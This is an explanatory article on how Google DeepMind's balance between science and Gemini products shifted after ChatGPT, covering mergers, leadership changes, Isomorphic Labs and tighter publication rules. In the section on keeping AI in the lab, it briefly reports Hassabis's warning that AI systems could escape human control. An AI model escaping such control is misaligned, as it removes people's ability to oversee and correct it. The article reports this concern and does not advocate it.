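# How Google DeepMind's balance between science projects and Gemini products shifted after ChatGPT

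## From research lab to developer of Gemini, 2010 to 2026

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It develops Gemini, a family of general AI models and the assistant app that runs on them, and carries out projects in biology, mathematics and other sciences. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought nine years earlier, with Google Brain, its own AI research team in California. Before the merger, DeepMind was best known for science, especially AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By August 2026, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. People inside and outside the lab disagree about whether its scientific work has suffered as a result.

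### The founding plan and the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that many people then thought general AI was science fiction and decades away. The founders planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, with no step for consumer products. The first step meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Scientific problems belonged to the second, but the lab also used them along the way to test its methods.

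DeepMind needed a great deal of money and computing power. In 2014 the founders sold the company to Google for around $650 million, and Hassabis went on running it from London, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The sale was supposed to let DeepMind pursue AGI with Google's funding, without having to make money itself. The founders also asked for an ethics board and a promise that Google would keep their technology out of military use.

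For years, DeepMind kept its focus on research. According to *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023), people inside Google typically saw it as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded the lab's costs under "Other Bets", its accounting category for investments with less immediate impact.

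DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, at one point using nonprofit organisations as a model. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that May. So when the AI market changed in 2022, DeepMind was still a subsidiary that Google could reorganise at will.

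### What each lab brought

DeepMind's first worldwide success was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo learned to judge positions largely by playing against itself. In Seoul in 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026).

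AlphaFold, which followed, is the standard example of narrow scientific AI, a system built for one scientific task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence alone. In 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company led by Hassabis, to build on AlphaFold. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work together, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

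Google Brain, which Google engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011, worked separately from DeepMind and much closer to Google's products. Its best-known contribution is the transformer, a design for neural networks that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer processes all the words of a passage together and learns how much each word should count in interpreting every other one. Because the computation runs in parallel, engineers can train such networks on enormous amounts of text. Nearly every large language model since then has used this design. OpenAI, a much smaller company than Google, used it to build ChatGPT and had the hit product that Google had not made from its own invention.

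### ChatGPT and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers feared for the search business and declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Within five months of the release, Hassabis was leading Google's effort to catch up, though he has since said that it might have been better to keep AI in the lab for longer.

The first sign was an accounting change. Alba and Love noted that in February 2023 Alphabet announced it would move DeepMind out of "Other Bets" and into its corporate costs, because other parts of the business were now using the lab's technology. The merger came on 20 April. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote in *Google DeepMind*, a message he published with Hassabis, that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told staff that they needed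 greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making, and neither he nor Pichai mentioned ChatGPT.

In his message, Hassabis kept much of the founding plan, in which AI would help solve humanity's biggest problems, but he also promised "AI research and products". Pichai wrote that the first big job for Dean, now Google's chief scientist, would be a series of powerful models able to handle several kinds of data. These models became Gemini. A separate division, Google Research, kept much of Google's other scientific work, including quantum computing, health and climate.

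Hassabis later gave a more practical reason for the merger, saying that even Google did not have enough computing power for two separate efforts at the frontier. A lab trains a large model in one long run on many thousands of chips, so a company that divides its chips between two rival runs is likely to end up with two weaker models. *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup* reports that Hassabis, on a podcast in April 2026, described catching up as largely a matter of "assembling together all the ingredients we already had", including computing power. This explains the merger better than the talk of synergy in 2023 because it accounts for the timing. Two labs could publish papers for a decade without getting in each other's way, but they were competing for the same machines once the aim was a single very large model.

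### From models to the app

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 and renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini two months later. At that point, Google DeepMind made the models, while Google's search and advertising division ran the chatbot app.

That changed in October 2024, when Pichai moved the app team to Google DeepMind. The Information, a technology news site, said the move corrected a mistake made at the merger, when Pichai put Hassabis in charge of research but not of how products reached the public. *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, lists two other transfers: in April 2024 Google consolidated the teams building general models, and in January 2025 it moved over the teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to access the models. Before the January transfer, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's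 cloud business, had disagreed about how quickly to develop product features.

Each of these moves enlarged Hassabis's domain, but also made the lab answerable for user numbers and launch dates, which a research lab can normally ignore. Reports of stricter rules for publishing the lab's research papers appeared in 2025. That year, Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, a second post as chief AI architect of Google, with the task of building Gemini into the company's products. Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in its early years and started its deep learning team. In the months that followed, some of the lab's other leaders lost influence and Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's direction, four people told Reuters (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

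### Gemini 3 and the delayed 3.5 Pro

The reorganisation worked for a while, by the measure that mattered most to Google. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model outperformed its rivals. OpenAI then declared a code red, as Google had done after the release of ChatGPT. The Gemini app had over 650 million monthly users at the launch of Gemini 3 and about 750 million at the end of the year.

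Google's lead was short-lived. At its developer conference in May 2026, it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. In the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) counted three missed deadlines in all. Three of the lab's engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding. One traced that failure to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as programming by themselves. Cai's sources agree that coding was the weak point, as the new model had trailed in internal coding tests.

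If the engineers are right, the lab fell behind because it was serving the wrong product, and its many science projects had little to do with it. The engineers spoke anonymously and have a stake in the matter, but a Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

The Gemini app passed 950 million users a month by August, although Micah Hill-Smith of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well without the best model, since it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. But when Pichai was asked in July how Google divides its scarce AI chips between its own needs and its customers', he said the first priority was to have what it needs "to compete at the frontier in terms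 of AGI development", as 9to5Google (2026) reported.

### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day. He and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day to start a company with three colleagues. Several others, including Jumper, had already left. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4 percent.

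Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" now that AGI felt close. Kavukcuoglu had a narrower theme in his own memo, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes. He wrote that the primary focus would be the clearest possible path to "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap".

Many London staff took the news badly. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that a lab that loses its chief executive without getting another is partly absorbed into the parent company. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson rejected this, saying Hassabis had an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, much of the leadership would stay in London, and the lab would keep separate leadership and its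 autonomy in research.

Other observers thought very little had changed. The Information wrote that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day and that Hassabis would remain its public face. Sebastian Mallaby, who spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis for a biography (Council on Foreign Relations, *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*), told Bloomberg that the change formalised an existing arrangement (赵, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*). He also thought it followed from the founding plan, because with AGI largely solved, Hassabis could sensibly turn from the science to its effects on society.

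The evidence supports Mallaby and The Information on who ran Gemini. Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed its management to deputies soon after starting it in 2023, and five said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Kavukcuoglu was therefore in charge of that work when deadlines were missed in 2026, which makes it hard to read the promotion as a verdict on Hassabis's management of the model. But the engineers' complaint was about the lab's standing within Google, which did change in August. The post of chief executive disappeared, and at a staff meeting the next day Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. Cai treats this as a further step in a loss of autonomy that began with the sale in 2014, and the failed talks of 2021 and the merger of 2023 fit that description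 well.

### Gemini 4 and the science teams

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next flagship on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. It went on general release on 13 October. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that, by Google's account, it ranked first on the Vals Index, a test of performance in finance, law, tax and programming. Google sold programmers access at half price until the end of November. It also said that its own engineers, working with Argon, had increased the code they submitted through AI agents by more than 35 percent. This directly addressed the weakness of the summer. By early December Google had released further versions, including Neon, Carbon (for difficult reasoning) and Hydrogen (for quick everyday programming), along with new tools for agents, speech and video.

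The new management can claim only part of the credit, since Google was already training Gemini 4 in July. Kavukcuoglu's double role may have changed how Google handles chips. According to 凤凰网科技, the Financial Times reported on 29 November that the role had helped settle internal fights over them.

It is less clear who is responsible for the science. In his message, Pichai put Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", the app and the developer teams under Kavukcuoglu, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a head of the science teams. Those teams belong to the unit that Kavukcuoglu leads, so formally they come under Kavukcuoglu too, with Hassabis as an adviser. They have kept working, and Google DeepMind (2026) released a map of the predicted effects of every single-letter change in human DNA in September and AlphaGenome 2, a model of how cells read DNA, in November. Hassabis still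 directly leads only one scientific organisation, Isomorphic Labs, which is a separate company.

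## Hassabis's case for keeping AI in the lab longer, and the case against it

In an interview the Guardian published on 4 August 2025, Hassabis said that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In April 2026 the video journalist Cleo Abram read him that sentence and asked what had been gained and lost since ChatGPT. He answered at length, and Versolexis has published a transcript.

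Many people know the remark only from viral posts that combine the two interviews. One post on Damus, a social media app, attributes the 2025 sentence to "a new interview" and opens with the claim that Hassabis admitted "we would've cured cancer before anyone ever used ChatGPT". Hassabis had said "maybe", and he had been talking about two different things, which are easier to separate in the longer answer.

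### Two claims in one remark

Hassabis told Abram that the field has reached the last stages of building AGI and should use the scientific method to get through them. In his ideal world, the best scientists would collaborate in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and understand each step before taking the next. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. He thought this approach might take one or even two decades longer. He favored it for safety, because people or states could use AI for harm, and AI systems could escape human control as they learn to complete whole tasks alone. He thought these dangers were only three or four years away.

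Hassabis also claims that narrow scientific AI can use algorithms from AGI research without being general itself. He would have liked to see many more systems like AlphaFold while the AGI work went on slowly, so that people could have had cures for cancer, new energy sources or new materials in the meantime.

AlphaFold, which did not require AGI, is a good example of what he means. At a meeting in 2021, his team was planning the usual kind of service, in which a scientist submits a protein sequence and waits for the predicted shape. Hassabis did a rough calculation on his phone. About 200 million proteins were known, and AlphaFold needed around ten seconds for each. One machine would take about 63 years to predict them all, but sixty-odd machines would take only a year. So the team predicted all of them and put the results in a free database. More than 3 million scientists now use AlphaFold.

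A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who sees no great danger in AGI might still think the chips now running chatbots would do more good in biology. Others might expect little from narrow systems but want AGI built slowly, because a mistake with it could be impossible to undo.

If AGI would cure diseases, delaying it by twenty years means twenty years without those cures. Hassabis would use narrow systems to make up for that loss. If they deliver less than he hopes, patients lose more by waiting for AGI, so the medical evidence bears on both his case for narrow systems and his case for delaying AGI.

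### What Hassabis counts as lost and gained

Hassabis described this as the ideal he would have chosen twenty or thirty years ago, but one of its assumptions proved wrong. He and his colleagues thought that AI might need one, two or three more breakthroughs before it could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were enough. General systems therefore became useful before anyone had built many narrow ones. OpenAI then scaled up the technique and released ChatGPT, and Hassabis believes that nobody, including OpenAI, expected it to spread as it did.

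The loss, as he sees it, is that every lab is now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", with the rivalry between the United States and China adding to the pressure. He set four gains against this:

- AI is progressing faster.
- The public can use systems that are perhaps three to six months behind those in the labs.
- Society can get used to AI in small steps, which he thinks is better than a sudden encounter with AGI.
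- Millions of users find faults that a lab's own testers would miss.

It is odd for Hassabis to count the first as a gain when he wants the last stages to take longer, and he limited it to AI's good uses. The last gain is a much bigger problem for his argument, because he wants scientists to understand each system before they build the next but also says that nobody can fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it. If that is right, a closed laboratory would have understood its models less well than Google understands Gemini.

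A joint project could release each model to the public and then study it for several years before training a stronger one. That would keep the testing and the gradual adjustment, and give up only the speed. But the AI would no longer be in the lab, and that famous phrase poorly describes the position Hassabis defends when he has time to explain it.

Hassabis dislikes the AI race but told Abram that he competes in it because "we have to deal with the world as we find it". He called himself a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer".

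### Whether Google could have waited

One objection is that Google could not have kept AI in the lab on its own. In a sense, it had already tried. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) summarises the Guardian interview, in which Hassabis said that leading labs had systems comparable to ChatGPT before it came out. The labs held them back because of flaws such as hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, but OpenAI released its system anyway. Google had also published the transformer, so any group with enough money could build on it.

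Hassabis can fairly reply that he wanted the whole field to wait, not Google alone. A CERN-like effort would have included the scientists who now work for Google's rivals. He can be right that the field should have waited even if no single company could have made that happen.

But physicists can share CERN partly because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be sold. AGI would be worth a fortune to the first company that had it, and governments would want it for their armed forces. Hassabis told Abram that he would love to see leading labs cooperate internationally on safety, together with universities and government safety institutes, but he did not explain what would make them join, or stay once one of them was ahead. The CERN idea is reasonable as a judgement on what went wrong, but it is not yet a plan.

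### The scientist and the competitor

Hassabis is also an unlikely critic of the race, because he has been trying to build AGI since 2010 and led Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI. Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, portrays him as a scientist who is also intensely competitive. He wants to answer what he calls "the screaming mystery" of the universe, including why anything exists and how consciousness arises. In one of Mallaby's stories, retold in a summary by tianpan.co (2026), Hassabis read the science fiction novel *Ender's Game* during his doctorate in neuroscience. Its hero is a boy genius who goes through extreme tests and becomes responsible for humanity's survival. Hassabis felt that someone had finally written a book about him, and a person who sees himself that way is unlikely to leave AGI to others.

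His forecasts also make it harder to blame OpenAI for the rush toward AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He said this matched Legg's 2010 prediction that it would take twenty years, and that "we're pretty much on track". By October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal, he expected AGI within two to three years. That is only a year or two ahead of Legg's date, so by Hassabis's own reckoning the race that followed ChatGPT has not brought AGI forward by much. The slow route he described to Abram would have put AGI in the 2040s, long after the date the founders had in mind. The two dates do not contradict each other, because Legg was making a forecast and Hassabis was describing a wish.

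In Hassabis's defence, he was urging caution before the AI race began, which is good evidence that he means what he says. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalled interviewing him in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said, and he compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Wanting to build AI is also compatible with wanting to build it slowly.

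Competition influenced Hassabis, who chose to race when he could no longer both keep AI in the lab longer and stay competitive. That may have been the right decision, since Google would probably have raced under someone else, perhaps someone less careful. But the head of every other lab can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them has a reason to slow down.

### Whether more time would have cured cancer

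The hope of curing cancer is the weakest part of the remark. In a 2022 column for Chemistry World, *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery*, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe argued that a missing protein structure seldom holds up a drug project. Most of the expensive failures come in human trials, when a drug aimed at the wrong target does nothing for the disease or has toxic effects that nobody predicted. Knowing the protein's shape does little to prevent either.

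Hassabis accepts much of this. He told Abram that drugs take ten years to develop on average, that only about 10 percent get through all the clinical stages, and that a protein's structure is "only one small part" of the process. Isomorphic Labs is trying to do more of that process by computer. Its systems design a compound that should attach to the right place on a protein and predict how strongly it will hold. They then check whether it would also attach to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. They alter the compound and repeat these steps many times, and only the final candidates go to the laboratory.

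This could remove some of the toxicity that worries Lowe. It does much less about the other cause of failure, because a compound can attach perfectly to a protein that turns out not to matter much in the disease. The trial results so far are consistent with this. In a 2024 review of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 percent. About 40 percent succeeded in Phase II, where researchers begin to learn whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though few of the drugs had got that far.

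Isomorphic has not yet reached Phase I. Hassabis had said the company would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). Isomorphic's competitor Insilico already had candidates in trials in China by then (Fortune, 2026). In May, Hassabis said he "misspoke" about the 2025 date and had meant preclinical work, which comes before any test on people (Quartz, 2026).

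Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion on 17 November. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*, writes that Hassabis would not give a new target date, but said submissions to regulators were on track and there would be more to announce in 2027. He counted more than 20 drug programmes, up from the 18 or 19 he mentioned to Abram in April. No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug.

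Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no data and did not name the first candidate. The company gave more detail about its software in a February technical report, which tested its design engine on molecular structures very unlike those in the training data. The engine placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of AlphaFold. That is a large improvement, but it is in predicting how molecules fit together, the part of the problem where AI was already strongest.

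On the usual ten-year schedule, Isomorphic's first drug would arrive around 2031, a decade after its founding, so none of this means that the company is failing. If all 20 programmes reached human trials and succeeded at the usual rate, about two would become medicines, though Isomorphic may well do better.

The schedule is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT delayed a cure. AlphaFold and Isomorphic both existed before ChatGPT, and Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds during the race that Hassabis regrets. Its drugs still have to go through laboratory work and human trials, which would take about as long if Google had never released Gemini.

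A more modest version of the claim is more plausible. With less pressure to build chatbots, DeepMind might have made more tools like AlphaFold for other sciences, and researchers would have used them. Abram had struggled to find a medicine that AlphaFold had speeded up, and asked Hassabis for his favourite example of its use. He chose a discovery in basic biology. Researchers had used AlphaFold to help work out the shape of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of protein that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. He also said that some drugs AlphaFold contributed to were now in clinical trials.

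### What Hassabis has said since

Hassabis has not become more cautious about medicine. When he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, he told staff that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer", according to the blog post *Cure all disease* (2026). Dina reports that in November he told Bloomberg that Isomorphic was building a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". The US regulator typically approves about fifty new drugs a year across all companies. But he is at least acting on his belief, since he planned to spend more time on Isomorphic.

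Hassabis has gone further on the pace of AGI than he did with Abram. In June he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and asked for "smart regulation" that can keep up with the technology, according to an account of his visit by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. Hassabis also agreed, writing on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

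This fits what he told Abram in April about the last stages of AGI. It also goes beyond dealing with the world as he finds it, because he was now supporting an attempt to change it. But Amodei's proposal is much weaker than a CERN for AI, since companies would go more slowly but remain rivals, each with its own models and secrets.

The endorsement also did not oblige Google to slow down alone, so Google would keep racing until the other companies agreed to slow down too. It announced Gemini 4 Argon eighteen days after Amodei's call. Hassabis no longer ran the lab by then, and the launch does not contradict anything he had said, since his ideal was always a joint effort.

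## The stricter publication rules reported in 2025

For years, DeepMind and Google Brain usually published papers explaining how they had built their systems. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former research scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), and did not name them.

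### What the Financial Times reported

The best-known rule is a six-month embargo on publishing generative AI papers that the lab considers "strategic", a word Mora also quotes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Researchers also had to get approval from several members of staff. DeepMind had reviewed papers before the merger too, but the scientists said the process had become more bureaucratic.

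According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former researchers told the newspaper that the lab was most reluctant to release work that could help competitors and work that made Gemini look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that managers had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, although publishing it would have embarrassed a rival. The employee who described the case to the Financial Times said managers feared the paper would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to the lab disputed this account, saying that the lab does not block papers on security flaws and publishes them once the affected company has had a chance to fix the problem. Nobody has identified the paper, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

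Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalls that Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The lab thus confirmed that it was changing its policies, but didn't say how. The accounts of the embargo, the approvals and the blocked papers all come from anonymous staff, and the more specific claims have fewer sources. Seven scientists described stricter vetting, three described the motive, and one told the story of the OpenAI paper. The general tightening is therefore well supported, but the individual cases are much less so.

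### How open Google had been

In 2004 Dean and another Google engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat, presented a paper on MapReduce, the system that let Google spread a computation over thousands of machines and keep going when some of them crashed. An essay in the London Review of Books (2025) describes it as astonishing that Google openly published something so central to its business. Google also published the 2017 transformer paper, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. DeepMind was just as keen to publish, and in 2022 it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to Sifted, using figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha.

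Google limited what its researchers could publish even before ChatGPT. Fudzilla's *Google to change AI ethics procedures* recounts a December 2020 Reuters report that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, and that internal reviewers had demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light. This happened in Google's own research division, not at DeepMind, but it was two years before ChatGPT, so competition from OpenAI can't be the only reason Google dislikes unflattering papers.

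Hassabis already had doubts about openness before ChatGPT. In a November 2022 interview with Time, he complained of "freeloaders" who read the field's research without contributing to it, and suggested that DeepMind might have to publish less.

Google Brain's researchers were the first to get a new publication rule, in February 2023. Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that Google would share papers only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its products. The Washington Post reported the change that May, and Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* summarises the Post's account. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, and its managers worried that some of them had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

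In principle, the 2023 rule could delay a paper longer than the six-month embargo, because a method that no product team had used yet could wait for years. It isn't known whether the embargo replaced the older rule or was added to it.

### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

The merged lab's first public dispute over openness concerned AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in Nature on 8 May 2024. Unlike earlier versions, it could predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and drugs. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. The site was restricted to non-commercial use and did not show how a protein behaves in the presence of a potential drug.

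Biologists were angry within the hour. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that colleagues were emailing one another to ask how anyone could make such claims when "We can't test them." Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Nature's policy normally requires authors to share their code. Dunbrack and other scientists sent the journal a protest letter on 14 May, and more than 1,000 people signed it.

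The lab and the journal explained the decision differently. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that Google DeepMind said a website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests. Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, appeared to suggest that the reason was biosecurity, the risk of someone using the system to make something dangerous. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that the lab never explicitly gave that reason. The commercial explanation is more believable because the site left out the predictions that a drug company would pay for.

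The lab relented within days and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list for users of molecular software, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that anyone could download the code for non-commercial work. Users had to apply for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which the code needs to make predictions. Approval took two or three days.

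By then Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had already built similar systems from the description in the Nature paper, so withholding the code had given Isomorphic a few months' lead at most. An embargo holds back the paper too, so the rules reported in 2025 go further than the decision that caused the protest. They are also much harder to protest against, because nobody outside the lab knows which papers are being held back. More than a thousand scientists could complain about AlphaFold 3 because they had read about it in Nature.

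### What six months is worth

Suppose a Google DeepMind team finished a new training method on the day Google released Gemini 3, the lab judged the method strategic, and the six-month publication embargo began immediately.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3, and the team finishes its method |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
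| By April 2026 | Google releases Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download |
| 18 May 2026 | The embargo ends and the paper may appear |
| Later in May 2026 | Google presents Gemini 3.5 Pro |
| By mid-June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are out |

Anthropic released Fable 5 about three weeks after the embargo ended, too soon to have used anything in the paper. Rivals need months to test a new method on small models before using it in a large training run. The first competing models to benefit would therefore probably have come out in the autumn of 2026, nearly a year after Google had the method. Without the embargo, they could have come out in the spring, so in this example the embargo set rivals back by roughly one generation of models.

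Gemma 4 came from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, so Google was still giving away a model closely related to its flagship while the paper was unpublished. But people who download a model can study its structure without learning how Google trained it, which is usually what a rival would most like to know.

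A six-month embargo would not have kept the transformer from OpenAI. It would have moved the paper from June to December 2017, almost five years before ChatGPT came out. Google would have had to keep the transformer secret permanently. The approvals may therefore matter more than the embargo, since a paper that several people must approve may never be published. One current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer paper now.

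### The case for withholding methods

A frontier lab spends enormous sums finding out which ideas work, and most don't. If it publishes the few that do, its competitors can use them without paying for the failed experiments. This would be fair if every lab published, but OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method. A lab that keeps publishing when its rivals don't helps pay for their research.

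Secrecy goes well beyond OpenAI. The metascientist John Ioannidis and his team found that over half of 317 AI companies that had at some point been private and worth more than $1 billion had never played a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, quotes two researchers who were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the transformer paper the classic warning, since Google patented parts of the technology and nobody paid Google for it. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan,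 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to control what outside evaluators may publish about their models, because they worry about trade secrets.

This is a good argument for delaying publication, but a weaker one for not publishing at all. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, has published a good deal that Google is free to use. Secrets of this kind also don't last long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, without publishing how it had trained it. By January 2025 DeepSeek had a comparable model and had published its method.

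Others defend secrecy on safety grounds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that his company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AGI would be so powerful that "it just does not make sense to open-source". *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from around the same time, praised DeepMind for avoiding hype and, its author suspected, quietly leaving some research unpublished. The author thought an AI arms race could kill everyone and preferred labs that would not contribute to one.

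Someone who shares Hassabis's worries about the pace of AGI should take this seriously, but it isn't the reason the scientists gave for the rules, and it covers only part of what they described. Fear of an arms race may justify hiding a better training method, but not a finding that Gemini is less safe than a rival, which is what people worried about safety most want to know.

### The case against

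Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She doubted the lab would release something as important as AlphaFold so readily again. Her general worry is reasonable, since modern AI grew out of methods that Google published and others improved. But AlphaFold is a poor example, because the reported embargo applies to generative AI papers of strategic value, and Google DeepMind has kept releasing tools for biologists.

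The complaint about product flaws is much harder to answer. Google can say that a new training method is a trade secret it paid for, but a weakness in Gemini affects the hundreds of millions of people who use it, and Google holds most of the evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have a financial incentive not to study or publicise findings that could hurt their products. It classifies 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, medical uses or false statements by models, so commercial secrecy explains little of the neglect. Still, a company that blocks a finished paper is hiding what it found, which a university does not do by neglecting Gemini's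 faults.

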